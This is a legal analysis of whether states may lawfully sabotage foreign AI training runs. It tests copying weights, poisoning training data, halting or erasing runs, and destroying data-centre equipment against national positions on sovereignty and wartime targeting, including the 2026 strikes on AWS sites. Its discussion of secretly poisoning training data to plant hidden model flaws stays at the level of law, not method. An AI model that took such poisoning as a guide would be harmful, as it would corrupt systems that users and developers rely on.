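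A state that meets all these conditions still cannot use the plea in two cases. The first is when the obligation it would breach rules out the plea, as some treaties do. The second is when the state has contributed to the situation, though CCDCOE's summary says the contribution must be substantial. The second exclusion is a serious problem for the governments most likely to consider sabotage, because a state that has spent years racing its rival to build the same technology has helped create the pressure that makes the rival's project dangerous. A country with no advanced AI programme would have a stronger case but would probably be less able to carry out the operation.

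A general complaint that a rival is developing dangerous AI would therefore almost certainly fail. Necessity is more plausible if an AI system is already out of its developer's control and spreading through other countries' networks, and the government responsible cannot or will not stop it. Briefly disabling the servers it runs on would resemble Norway's example. Germany and the Netherlands would not require the acting state to establish first who was responsible. Even then, the articles leave open whether the acting state would owe compensation for the damage.

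The plea of necessity is also of little use to a victim of data poisoning. As Kurosaki points out, it is hard to prove that a hidden flaw is an imminent peril when it may cause harm months or years later.

### Self-defence

Self-defence is the only one of these justifications that permits force. Britain and some other states accept that a state may defend itself before an armed attack begins if the attack is imminent. The response must be necessary and proportionate.

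Even the broader American view, which allows self-defence against any unlawful use of force, does not allow a state to claim self-defence against another state's AI development alone. Corn and Jensen conclude that China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack, or even a use of force, against the United States, and that this rules out self-defence.

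## Would sabotaging an AI training run be lawful under each position?

Under the British position, a state may lawfully interfere with a foreign company's AI training run in most ways that don't break equipment or cut off the public's electricity. Under the African Union's position, almost any interference is unlawful. Governments that judge an operation by its effects take positions between these two, and they disagree most about operations that harm only software and data.

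### An invented case

Suppose a private company is training a general-purpose AI model on 50,000 chips, all in one data centre in its home country. The run lasts three months and uses about 108 million chip-hours, which cost about $216 million at an assumed $2 each. The model has no military customer. Operators working for another state interfere with the run from abroad, so no agent enters the country. The two states are at peace, and the victim can prove who was responsible. The attacker makes no demand and has no valid excuse, such as countermeasures or necessity.

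The attacker carries out one of these operations:

1. **Copying.** After two months, the operators copy the weights and alter nothing.
2. **Poisoning.** They secretly corrupt some of the training data. The finished model has a hidden flaw, which the company discovers a year later.
3. **Halt.** The run stops for two weeks while the company restores its software. The chips are unharmed, but the company loses about $34 million worth of chip time.
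4. **Erasure.** After two months, the operators delete the weights and every backup. The machines still work, but $144 million worth of computation is gone.
5. **Destruction.** Cooling equipment worth $10 million breaks beyond repair. Nobody is hurt.
6. **Blackout.** To stop the data centre, the operators cut off electricity to a region of 400,000 people for two days. Nobody is hurt and nothing breaks.

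The entries below are inferences from what governments have published. The Russian column covers existing law only.

| Operation | Britain | United States | Effects-based view | Pure sovereignty | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Lawful | Probably lawful | Probably lawful | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unclear |
| Poisoning | Probably lawful | Unclear | Disputed | Unlawful if the operators entered the company's systems | Probably unlawful | Unclear |
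| Halt | Probably lawful | Unclear | Disputed | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unclear |
| Erasure | Probably lawful | Unclear | Probably unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unclear |
| Destruction | Probably unlawful, as force | Probably unlawful, as force | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful | Probably unlawful, as force |
| Blackout | Probably unlawful, as intervention | Unclear | Probably unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unclear |

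Customary international law generally binds all states alike, so the columns are competing accounts of the same law. If the attacker held the British view and the victim held the African Union's, a court would have to decide which was right.

Most of the American entries are unclear because the United States says only that operations below the level of force may be unlawful "in certain circumstances". Russia accepts that the UN Charter applies in cyberspace, so it probably considers destruction unlawful, but its detailed proposals concern a future treaty. Those proposals would cover the blackout as an attack on critical infrastructure. They would also cover poisoning, the halt and erasure if the attacker meant to undermine the other state's sovereignty or the data centre counted as critical infrastructure. They might not cover copying at all.

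### Harm to software and data

The two-week halt is a close case under the effects-based view. In the texts collected by CCDCOE, Norway says encrypting data can be a violation if the data is unusable "for a substantial period of time". Two weeks is about a sixth of the planned run, so a Norwegian lawyer could reasonably call it substantial. Canada would probably disagree, because it doesn't usually object to an operation that only forces the victim to reinstall an operating system. Canada also considers how far an operation disrupts economic and societal activities, but a delay at one company, with no effect on its customers, is a weak example of such disruption. Germany would look at all the circumstances.

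Erasure is more serious, even though the data centre could start a new run the next morning. In Norway's view, making data unusable for a few weeks can count as a loss of functionality, so deleting it permanently should count too. The Tallinn experts who did not count altered data as a violation could argue that the chips, cooling and software all still work, and that the company has lost a product rather than infrastructure.

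The costs also make a strictly physical test hard to defend. Such a test would treat breaking $10 million worth of cooling equipment as a violation of sovereignty, but not deleting $144 million worth of computation. The Tallinn experts counted permanently disabled equipment as damage, and erased weights are just as useless to their owner. The experts' reasoning therefore supports treating erasure as a violation, though not all of them reached that conclusion.

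Under the British position, the legality of the erasure depends on whether it amounts to intervention. Braverman's economic examples all concerned systems that serve the whole country, and one company's unfinished model is not comparable. Britain might see the erasure differently if the company were the country's only advanced AI developer and the government had based its technology policy on that company. Even then, the government would be free to choose its policy, although it would temporarily lose the means to carry it out.

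### Broken equipment and power cuts

Britain compares cyber operations with physical ones. If foreign agents had blown up the cooling equipment, most lawyers would say that their state had used force. But the damage, $10 million of replaceable equipment, is smaller than Stuxnet's, and some lawyers require a minimum severity for force. If the damage fell below that minimum, the British position would probably leave the victim with no rule to invoke. A government that recognises sovereignty as a rule could call the operation unlawful even if it was not force.

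The United States holds that a state may defend itself against any unlawful use of force, so it might hesitate to call breaking the cooling equipment a use of force when nobody was hurt. Any forcible response would also have to be necessary, which is hard to show if the attack is over.

CCDCOE's lawyers have analysed a blackout like this one in *Scenario 03*, where one state's intelligence service cuts off electricity to tens of thousands of households in another, some of them for days. The power company's systems show everything as normal, so technicians have to restart the network by hand, and the government sends emergency crews and generators. Nobody is injured and no equipment breaks.

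CCDCOE doubts that this is a use of force, and calls the question of sovereignty "controversial" because the effects are reversible and nothing was destroyed. It also gives the counterargument that a government forced to send aid loses part of its ability to run its own affairs. This argument seems strong for a blackout affecting 400,000 people. Germany also does not require physical damage. The blackout is therefore probably unlawful under the effects-based view. It might also be a use of force if it foreseeably cut off hospitals and patients died.

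Whether the blackout is intervention depends on how coercion is defined. CCDCOE says the answer in its scenario depends on the attacker's purpose, such as making the other government change its policing. In the invented case, the attacker only wants to stop a company's computers, and the residents lose power because they live nearby. If coercion means forcing a government to decide something, the blackout is probably not intervention. Under Braverman's wider definition it probably is, since cutting off power to housing was one of her examples.

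Of the six operations, Britain would probably call only the blackout an intervention. A state that held the British view could avoid intervention, and spare the residents, by interfering only with the company's software. It could delete the weights and destroy two months of work without, in its own view, breaking the law.

### Corn and Jensen on careful sabotage

In *"Attacking" Big Data*, Corn and Jensen (2023) ask whether the United States could lawfully slow China's AI development by interfering with its data. They conclude that precise operations might do so "without crossing any thresholds barred by international law". They say in their summary for the Lieber Institute that they are not advocating such operations.

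In applying the rule on intervention, they look mainly at the attacker's aim. Whether the data is public or private may affect whether a matter reserved to the state is involved, but it matters little to the question of coercion. They would also consider where the data came from and how valuable it is at that stage of AI development. They add that no rule makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself, and they compare it with espionage.

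States have long used sabotage outside war. In 1916, before the United States entered the First World War, Germany blew up war supplies in New York harbour. In the early 1980s, the United States reportedly supplied the Soviet Union with sabotaged software that led to a major pipeline disaster. These cases are poor evidence that the law allows peacetime sabotage, because states seldom defend it as lawful.

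In their Lieber Institute summary, Corn and Jensen test sabotage only against the rules on force and intervention. They conclude that operations that break neither rule "would not otherwise be barred by international law". The chapter's abstract lists "principles of state sovereignty" among its subjects, but it also states the conclusion in terms of force and intervention. That conclusion follows only if sovereignty is not a rule of its own, as Corn argued with Robert Taylor in 2017. Most governments that have published a position treat sovereignty as a rule.

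Part of the conclusion could hold even without the premise. Germany and Canada might regard the harm as negligible if the corruption made a model only slightly worse, but such an operation would hardly slow a national AI programme. An operation with a large enough effect to be worthwhile would also be more likely to violate sovereignty under the effects-based view.

The purpose of the operation causes a similar problem for the rule on intervention. Corn and Jensen are considering how to hold back China, which has announced a strategy to lead the world in AI by 2030. China could reply that such an operation aims to deprive it of control over its own technology policy, and since July 2026 it has claimed that every country has a right to choose its own path in AI. The best answer is that a state's right to choose a policy does not include a right to see it succeed. That answer is convincing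 when the target is one company's training run, but less so when the target is a whole industry and the attacks continue for years.

Corn and Jensen also assume that the operation can be precise. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026), a report on a workshop mostly about wartime law, casts doubt on this. Participants agreed that the effects of sabotaging an adversary's AI system could be hard to foresee. A poisoned model may pass errors on to other systems, for example by writing code for them, and the sabotage may go unnoticed for a long time. Canada counts unintended consequences when deciding whether an operation has violated sovereignty, so a state that expected only trivial harm could find later that it had broken the law.

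### Kurosaki on theft and poisoning

Kurosaki writes about the same gap from the victim's side. A company cannot recall stolen weights, and the thief can remove the developer's safeguards. Yet neither the effects-based test nor the British rule on intervention covers the theft, because the company's own model still works and the government can still make its own decisions.

Kurosaki is right about copying, at least for governments such as Canada and New Zealand, which say that espionage doesn't violate sovereignty. He also considers an intermediate view, on which any harm above a trivial level is enough to violate sovereignty. He treats US export controls on advanced model weights, which were imposed for national security reasons, as evidence that losing the weights is more than a trivial harm. But the United States rescinded those controls in May 2025, and their purpose was to limit what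 other countries could gain from the weights. A theft can benefit the thief greatly and still do little damage on the victim's territory.

His argument about poisoning is more open to dispute. He concedes that it is "contestable" whether hidden corruption counts as a loss of functionality, because one could say that the model is impaired from the moment of poisoning. He replies that nobody can demonstrate the impairment until the flaw appears, perhaps months or years later, by which time the protection would be too late to be of much use.

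This is mainly a problem of proof. If the company in the invented case finds the flaw after a year, its government can argue that the violation took place when the attacker corrupted the data. Costa Rica says that infrastructure can lose functionality when the operating system or database it relies on "stops functioning as intended". A training dataset that produces a flawed model arguably meets that description. But Costa Rica's example is ransomware, which stops a system openly, so Costa Rica may not have had hidden flaws in mind.

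Pure sovereignty makes a violation easier to prove, because the victim only has to show that someone entered its systems without permission, but the victim still has to discover the intrusion first. The position also might not cover corrupted public data, a gap Kurosaki doesn't discuss. He cites research showing that an attacker could have corrupted parts of the web-scale datasets behind major AI models for as little as $60. Developers assemble these datasets largely from public material. If a company collects the corrupted material itself, the attacker may never have entered any computer in the company's country. The African Union's rule forbids unauthorised access to infrastructure on another state's territory, so it might not apply.

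France's rule would probably apply, because it also covers "any effects produced on French territory by digital means". But that part of the French position requires proving effects, which Kurosaki hoped to avoid. To protect against poisoning, a government would need a rule against corrupting data as well as one against unauthorised entry.

He also says that manipulating training data falls outside the British rule on intervention because it leaves a state free to choose its policies. This seems right for a model that a company offers to the public. It is less certain if the government later uses the model for a task such as assessing tax returns and the flaw makes officials lose control of the results. Britain could call some data poisoning unlawful under Braverman's wider definition of coercion, which is part of what Lawfare called "an expanded interpretation" of the rule. But it would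 have to trace the harm from the corrupted data to the government function.

### A state programme as the target

Private ownership makes little legal difference when an operation destroys equipment. In CCDCOE's collection, Norway and Poland both say that a state's sovereignty protects private as well as public infrastructure. Ownership matters more when an operation causes no damage, because the Tallinn Manual still protects "inherently governmental functions" in that case.

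Suppose the defence ministry is training the model for air defence. Canada lists national defence among the protected functions, and Norway gives the example of altering or deleting data to interfere with key defence activities. The poisoning, the halt and the erasure would all be easier to call violations than if the target were a private company. The attacker could reply that the armed forces were not yet using the model, so the operation had not interfered with anything they were doing. That reply would be stronger if the model were a research project than if it were about to enter service.

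A contract with the government would not necessarily turn a company's work into a governmental function. Norway extends protection to private bodies that exercise powers delegated by the state, but a company that sells software to a ministry usually exercises no such powers.

State ownership may weaken a complaint about copying, because stealing military secrets is traditional espionage, which many governments accept as lawful. Stealing from a company is more controversial, and Austria has named industrial espionage as a possible violation of sovereignty. Kurosaki asks why breaking into AI training infrastructure should be any different if breaking into a chip manufacturer's systems is a breach. Governments that agree with Austria don't seem to have a good reason to distinguish the two.

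### Designated critical infrastructure

Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024. In *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty*, a 2026 article on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, Tsvetelina van Benthem notes that such designations matter mainly in domestic law, where they can require operators to reduce risks and report incidents. She adds that treating AI infrastructure as critical may also affect how sovereignty obligations apply. She assumes that those obligations exist, but Britain denies that they do.

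Classifying AI training infrastructure as critical would probably have only a modest effect. Germany treats a target's critical status only as an indication of a violation, partly because states have no common definition of the term. This limit is sensible because a government could otherwise expand other states' duties by adding to its own list. CCDCOE also concludes that international law contains no separate rule against cyber operations on critical infrastructure, noting that such operations are common and that victims have rarely condemned them as unlawful.

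Designation could still matter in a close case such as the two-week halt. It would be evidence that the host government considered the facility important before the attack, and the attacker could not easily claim to have been unaware of this. But designation alone would not prove that the halt had serious effects. The Czech Republic, for example, considers whether a disruption had a significant impact on the economy or national security. Data centres that hold hospital records or process payments provide services people need every day, but a cluster used only for training may have no users yet, so stopping it for two weeks might inconvenience nobody outside the company.

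Under China's and Russia's proposals, the label could make more difference if each state may decide for itself what is critical. Under the British position, the label doesn't create a sovereignty claim. At most, it would help Britain argue that an attack on its data centres had deprived it of control over something essential, and so amounted to intervention.

### An American company's cluster in a third country

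Now suppose the company is American but the 50,000 chips are in another country. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, describes two grounds on which governments may claim jurisdiction over them. The host state has jurisdiction because the building is on its territory, while the operator's home state can regulate the company because of its nationality. The United States might therefore be able to order the company to restrict who uses the chips, but that power wouldn't make the data centre American territory.

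A third state that breaks the cooling equipment violates the host state's sovereignty. The host can demand reparation and, if necessary, take countermeasures. The United States has lost nothing on its own territory except perhaps money, so on the French and Canadian view it could not take countermeasures on the host's behalf. It would have a stronger claim if the operation also stopped computers in the United States or erased backups the company kept there.

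The host's interests may differ from the company's. CircleID, a website on internet policy, describes physical attacks on large data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in early 2026 that paralysed local financial services. A host government would have an obvious reason to complain about such harm. It might care much less about someone copying an American company's weights, even if it held the pure sovereignty view and could call the copying unlawful. It could also consent to the operation, perhaps because it feared the model or wanted better relations with the attacker. The operation would then not violate its sovereignty, and the United States could not complain of a violation on its behalf.

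Some governments' wording could also give the company's home state a claim. China's 2021 text covers unauthorised penetration of networks "in the territory or within the jurisdiction of another State". If "jurisdiction" includes authority based on a company's nationality, the United States could use China's words to object to a Chinese intrusion into an American cluster abroad. Iran refers to systems "under the control of another state", which might cover a cluster that the American government itself operated. Israel has asked, without answering, whether a government has a sovereign interest in its data stored on a cloud provider's servers in another country. That question would arise directly if a government trained a military model on rented chips abroad.

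## What changes if the two states are already at war?

In an armed conflict, the legality of sabotage depends mainly on the law of targeting, the part of humanitarian law that limits what each side may attack. The debate over whether sovereignty is a rule matters much less, because the two states are already using force on each other's territory. These limits on attacks apply to both sides, whoever started the war.

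Attackers may aim only at military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. They may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also take feasible precautions, such as checking what the target is and choosing the method that harms civilians least. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out these rules. Iran, Israel and the United States are not parties to it, but the rules bind them as customary international law.

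An object is a military objective only if it makes an "effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying or disabling it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. Every other object is civilian.

Most of these rules restrict only "attacks" and protect only people and "objects". Governments disagree about whether switching off a computer is an attack and whether a file is an object.

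### Where governments stand

The Protocol defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary. On the narrow reading, a cyber operation qualifies only if the attacker can reasonably expect it to kill or injure people or damage things. On the wide reading, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supports, disabling a system is enough, even without physical damage. In a similar argument about data, one side says that objects are things people can see and touch, and the other says that the law should protect at least some civilian data.

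*International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a UNIDIR report by Biggio and Kastelic (2026), groups the published national positions by their answers. It found 24 states that mention attacks and only 11 that discuss data. It doesn't name every state in the larger groups, so two of the lists below are incomplete.

| Question | Narrow view | Wide view | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must an attack cause physical harm? | Yes (6 states): Australia, Britain, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Israel, New Zealand | No (12 states), including Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, France, Germany, Ireland, Japan, Pakistan and Slovenia | 6 states |
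| Is data an object? | No (2 states): Denmark and Israel | Yes (7 states), including Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, France and Germany | 2 states |

States divide differently here than they do over sovereignty. The Czech Republic and New Zealand accept a sovereignty rule that Britain rejects, but all three take the narrow view of attacks. Biggio and Kastelic do not name the United States, China or Russia on either side of either question. The absence of China and Russia is unsurprising, given their caution about humanitarian law in cyberspace.

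The positions in the narrow group differ more than the table shows. Israel explicitly requires that an attack be expected to cause death, injury or physical damage. It counts a shutdown that leads to such harm, for example cutting the power at a military airfield so that an aircraft crashes. Britain says only that the effects must be the same as or similar to those of a kinetic attack. New Zealand counts loss of functionality if it is equivalent to what a kinetic attack would cause.

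In the wide group, France and Costa Rica consider whether the system still provides its service, not only whether it is physically damaged. Germany includes harm to the information stored on a system. Pakistan focuses on data that critical infrastructure needs, and Japan gives the example of medical institutions that can no longer function.

### Erasing a civilian model's weights

Suppose the two states in the invented peacetime case were instead at war when operators deleted the unfinished model and all the backups of a company with no military customers.

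On the Danish and Israeli view, this is probably not an attack, because nobody is hurt, nothing physical breaks and the weights are not an object. The rules on proportionality and precautions in attack would therefore not apply, but the attacker would still have a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians and civilian objects.

It is less clear whether the attacker could lawfully target a civilian company. Biggio and Kastelic write in their general account that even operations short of an attack may be directed only against military objectives, but in a worked example they conclude that the rule of distinction does not limit such an operation. The general account seems closer to the Protocol, which requires states to direct their military "operations", not just their attacks, against military objectives. A lawyer who took the narrow view could reply that weights are not an object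 and therefore cannot be a civilian object.

Britain would have to decide whether deleting the only copies of a model is similar to burning the disks that hold them.

Under the German or French position, the deletion is probably an unlawful attack on a civilian object. But some supporters of the wide view would protect only "essential" civilian data. The ICRC's examples include medical records, tax records, bank accounts and companies' client files. Costa Rica's list includes corporate data, which could cover model weights, but civilians don't depend on an unfinished model as they do on their medical records. The Lieber Institute workshop on AI and cyber operations also discussed classifying models as "process data" and their training data as "content data". Weights and training data might then have different legal protection.

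A state that accepts the wide view of attacks but has not decided about data would have to determine whether the erasure disabled anything. If customers were already using the model, the erasure stopped a service. If training was still under way, the company lost its work, but the data centre functions as before.

Ukraine's military intelligence service announced a comparable operation in December 2023, saying it had destroyed Russia's entire tax database. Dawn's *Cyber operations and international law* (2025) explains that the operation violated the laws of war if civilian data counts as an object, and that if it doesn't, those laws might not apply to the operation at all. The case for protecting a tax database is stronger than for protecting model weights, because government services depend on the database.

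Copying the weights would be easier to justify than deleting them, because humanitarian law does not prohibit states from spying on civilian targets.

### When a training cluster becomes a target

Military use can remove the protection. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis from March 2026, says that a data centre qualifies as a military objective if it trains, updates or runs military AI, or if the armed forces plan to use it that way. A cluster that produced a targeting model last year but now trains a chatbot does not qualify on the basis of its earlier work.

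The remaining case is a general-purpose model that an army might one day license. The Pentagon's law of war manual says that an object's contribution to military action need not be direct or proximate, while an International Law Association study group requires a proximate link between the object and the fighting. Neither test should cover a model that the army might never use, because the military advantage of an attack must be definite. On the prevailing view, an attacker who doubts whether an object is a military target must treat it as civilian. Even if the developer has a contract with the armed forces, the question is still whether the particular facility serves them.

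### Disabling a shared data centre

If a data centre runs targeting software for the army on some servers and serves banks and hospitals on the rest, the military use makes the building and its networked servers a military objective, according to Just Security. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* argues instead that a data centre is not a single object, and that lawyers must assess the building, the servers, and the data and applications separately. The second approach suits cyber operations better, because an intruder may be able to disable one group of servers and leave the others running.

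If the enemy shuts down the whole centre for two days without damaging it, governments that take the narrow view would generally not call this an attack, so the enemy would not have to weigh the disruption to civilians against the military advantage, except under the duty of constant care. If the enemy could foresee that hospital patients would die, these governments would call the shutdown an attack, and the enemy would have to weigh the harm to civilians.

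On the wide view, the shutdown is an attack on a lawful target, so the enemy must consider proportionality. This may protect civilian users less than it appears to, because the harm to be weighed consists of death, injury and damage to civilian objects. Just Security reports that lawyers have not settled whether a loss of functionality ever counts, though they agree that mere inconvenience does not. Losing access to bank accounts for two days might therefore not count unless customers go hungry as a result.

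Permanently deleting the banks' and hospitals' records is different. If data is an object, the deletion is civilian damage, and the enemy must include it in the proportionality calculation. Malware that spreads through the centre without distinguishing military from civilian data would be indiscriminate, and therefore unlawful regardless of the military advantage.

Treating data as an object also makes military data a possible target. Biggio and Kastelic point out that an attacker with a choice might then have to delete the army's files instead of destroying the building that holds them, if this gave a similar advantage with less danger to civilians. If data is not an object, only the building and the hardware can be military objectives.

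The United States and Israel hold a more permissive view of physical attacks on shared buildings. When an attacker cannot hit one part of an object without damaging the rest, they treat the whole as a military objective and leave its civilian parts out of the proportionality assessment. The ICRC would count the civilian servers in that assessment. This difference could decide whether bombing a data centre was lawful, because fire usually spreads beyond the army's servers.

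### The Gulf strikes of March 2026

On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones struck data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Because the strikes were physical, nobody disputes that they were "attacks", and they are not evidence of how governments think the law applies to hacking.

Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that, according to AWS, drones had "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged its infrastructure. It is unclear whether Iran was aiming at the Bahrain site. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and the water used to put out fires did further damage. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food delivery apps.

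Cloud companies divide each region into "availability zones" so that if one fails, the others can take over. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that the strikes impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. In September, AWS said it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups or copied data. Some of the losses in Bahrain may date from after 1 March, because SMEX, a digital rights group, records further Iranian attacks on AWS facilities there in March and April.

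Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility. Iranian state television said the aim was "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. But an attacker has to establish what a target does before striking it, as Just Security points out.

No public evidence shows that any armed force was using the three sites. An analysis in Just Security called it unlikely that the United States stored sensitive military data there, since Pentagon rules normally keep such data in the United States or on American bases. Military use of the sites to run AI models near the fighting was more plausible, because distance causes delay. The analysis concluded that the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no military use and were not about to have one. If they did have a military use, too little was known to judge whether the strikes were proportionate.

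Others were less cautious. Vincent Boulanin, a researcher on military AI, said in *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war* (Euronews, 2026) that the target was very likely purely civilian and the strike therefore unlawful. In *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026), Moffet and Travers called the Iranian strikes likely war crimes. They also warned that reported American and Israeli strikes on at least two data centres in Tehran risked being indiscriminate, though they had too little information to reach a conclusion.

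On the public evidence, the Iranian strikes were probably unlawful. Armed forces keep their use of commercial servers secret, but Iran still needed information about these particular sites before attacking, and its own explanation suggests it lacked it. Calling the strikes war crimes is harder to support without knowing what the Iranian commanders believed they were hitting.

The lost files are also a practical example of the argument about data. In Denmark's and Israel's view, Iran had to consider damage to buildings and servers but not the loss of customers' data as such. In Germany's view, Iran also had to consider the loss of data, to the extent that it could foresee it. How much it could foresee might be disputed, because AWS designs its services to survive the failure of a zone, and the damage in Bahrain exceeded what they could withstand.

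### Russia, Ukraine and the AI industry as a target

Russia and Ukraine began striking each other's data centres in autumn 2026, again by physical means. The Russian defence ministry said it hit four Ukrainian centres to reduce communications and disrupt military logistics and troop control, according to Xinhua's *Russia raids Ukrainian data centers* (2026). Achieving any of those aims would be a military advantage if the centres served the armed forces. One strike in September also interrupted several television channels.

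In October the Ukrainian drone maker Fire Point said its drones had disabled parts of the largest data centre of Yandex, the Russian technology company. Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) described such strikes in terms of their effect on Russian AI. That effect alone would be too broad a justification, because a country's AI industry serves its armed forces only in part, and slowing the whole industry may bring no definite military advantage. Ukraine would need to show that the Yandex site contributed to military action, for example by running models that Russian forces used.

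### Clusters in neutral countries, and the duty to separate

A belligerent may also depend on a cluster of chips in a country that is not at war. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) warns that the other side might then feel compelled to strike far from the fighting. Peacetime rules would still govern relations between the attacker and the neutral country, so the dispute over sovereignty would matter again if the attacker disabled the cluster by cyber means.

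States that host data centres must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control from enemy attacks. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) note in *Data Centers at War* that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres may determine the risks civilians face later. South Korea keeps sensitive defence data in a dedicated centre, and when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian services were unaffected.

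Moffet and Travers argue that states must physically separate military from civilian data centres. UNIDIR treats this as an open question, and governments have considerable room to interpret the word "feasible". Israel has argued that commercial clouds provide advanced chips and storage that state-owned centres cannot match. Any armed force could make the same argument if it needed tens of thousands of chips to train a model and could find them only in a cluster it shared with civilians.

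## Do states choose their legal positions to suit their own cyber operations?

To some extent they do. Self-interest explains fairly well how much room governments leave in the law for their own spying and disruption, but it explains less well which governments accept a sovereignty rule. The simplest version of the hypothesis is that states with strong offensive capabilities keep the rules loose, while likely targets want them strict. Kurosaki calls this a trade-off between protection and latitude. A strict rule lets a government call an intrusion unlawful and take countermeasures, but it also applies to its own agencies' operations abroad.

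Many governments have an interest in both carrying out cyber operations and defending against them. RUSI's *UN Norms*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, puts the number of countries with offensive cyber capabilities at perhaps fifty, and all of them also have networks to protect. The hypothesis predicts that each will favour whichever interest matters more to it.

### Britain, the United States and the African Union

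Britain's legal position fits its cyber operations well. It denies that a sovereignty rule exists, and such a rule could make many of GCHQ's intrusions into foreign networks unlawful even when they damage nothing. Kurosaki similarly says that while US capabilities dominate, a rule would mainly restrict the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence, and Cyber Command. If China caught up, the United States might gain more from the rule's protection than it lost.

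Ney gave the clearest account of why a rule that sovereignty forbids disrupting computers abroad would be inconvenient for the Pentagon. In principle, the Pentagon could accept the rule and justify its operations as countermeasures. But countermeasures require an unlawful act by an identified state, and Ney said that lawyers often cannot establish both in the time available. In these circumstances, which the department believes are common, countermeasures "would not be available", and Cyber Command would have to wait or break the law. Ney's account shows that "defend forward", the strategy of disrupting attacks at their source, would be hard to carry out under such a rule, though it doesn't prove that the lawyers chose their position to suit the operations.

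The African Union's position also fits the pattern, because Kurosaki describes its 55 members as overwhelmingly targets of cyber operations. The organisation may have been a target itself. In 2018 the French press reported that computers at its Chinese-built headquarters in Addis Ababa had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years, which China denied. The African Union's 2024 position would make this kind of copying unlawful even though it damages nothing. Austria also published its position after a large cyberattack on its foreign ministry.

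But being attacked does not always lead a government to take a stricter legal position. In 2015 the United States discovered that intruders had copied the background-investigation records of more than 21 million people from the Office of Personnel Management. Officials suspected China. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA and the NSA, called it "honorable espionage work". A year later, the State Department's legal adviser still said that remotely accessing a device abroad is not unlawful in itself. The hypothesis can explain this restraint, since a government that wants to copy similar files from other countries has little reason to call the copying illegal.

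### Capable states that accept the rule

France and the Netherlands both have capable cyber services, and both accept that sovereignty is a rule of international law. In January 2018, Dutch media reported that Dutch intelligence had broken into a Russian hacking group's network and watched it for at least a year. The Dutch government endorsed the Tallinn Manual's rule on sovereignty in 2019. France's armed forces ministry announced a doctrine for offensive cyber operations in January 2019 and published one of the strictest legal positions of any government that September.

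The Dutch case is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it first appears, because the rule the Netherlands endorsed does not clearly forbid spying. The government could accept the rule and still watch Russian hackers from inside the hackers' network.

Canada did something similar. Lahmann points out that a 2019 Canadian statute lets the country's signals intelligence agency "degrade, disrupt, influence, respond to or interfere with" the capabilities of foreign states and groups. Three years later Canada accepted the sovereignty rule, but only for operations that cause significant harm, and it exempted espionage. In 2021 Japan also adopted an effects-based position. Kurosaki writes that Japan now relies on the freedom this leaves for the "remote access and neutralization measures" in its new system of active cyber defence. The law creating that system dates from 2025, so Japan can't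 have written its position to excuse operations already under way, though it may have wanted to keep the option open.

These cases support the narrower hypothesis that operational needs influence where a government sets the threshold for a violation more than whether it accepts sovereignty as a rule. A government can recognise sovereignty as binding, keep the right to complain about destructive attacks, and set the threshold above most of what its own agencies do. This position may serve a government better than Britain's, because it gives up less legal protection and does not leave the government isolated.

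France doesn't fit even the narrower version. If any unauthorised entry is a violation, French intelligence officers violate international law whenever they enter a foreign government's network without permission. France may have accepted this consequence to gain a broad right to respond to attacks. If so, it has taken a position against its own operational interest, which would make the position better evidence of what it believes the law to be. France may instead be relying on the wording of its paper, which describes only operations against France, in which case the position would restrict its own operations very little.

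### Why China and Russia can afford a strict rule

Other governments regularly accuse China and Russia of large intrusions, yet both strongly defend sovereignty. Kurosaki cites a 2015 speech in which Xi Jinping insisted that no state should "engage in, connive at or support" cyber activities that undermine another country's national security. Russia promises in its information security doctrine to protect the country's "information sovereignty". If states simply chose legal positions to suit their own operations, both governments would be expected to argue for loose rules.

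One explanation is that these states give up little by supporting a strict rule, because a government that denies its operations doesn't need the law to permit them. The rule also supports their claim to control networks at home, and it might restrain a stronger rival. According to RUSI, Russia first proposed a binding agreement to limit American military development of a technology in which Russia was far behind.

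Britain and the United States say openly that they conduct offensive cyber operations and that lawyers review them, so they need a legal position that allows the lawyers to approve them. A permissive position may therefore be a sign that a government takes legal advice seriously, because a government that intended to ignore the law could endorse the strictest rule and conduct the same operations anyway.

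This explanation is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. If a strong attacker can take a loose position to get legal cover or a strict one because it plans to deny everything, any position would confirm the hypothesis. Changes over time are a better test, because a government's legal tradition and alliances usually change more slowly than its capabilities. In the United States, for example, Pentagon lawyers thought in 1999 that states might come to treat electronic intrusions as violations of sovereignty. By 2020, after the United States had built Cyber Command, the Pentagon saw no general prohibition on operations that took place in other countries but fell short of intervention or force.

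### Denying an intrusion and claiming a right to it

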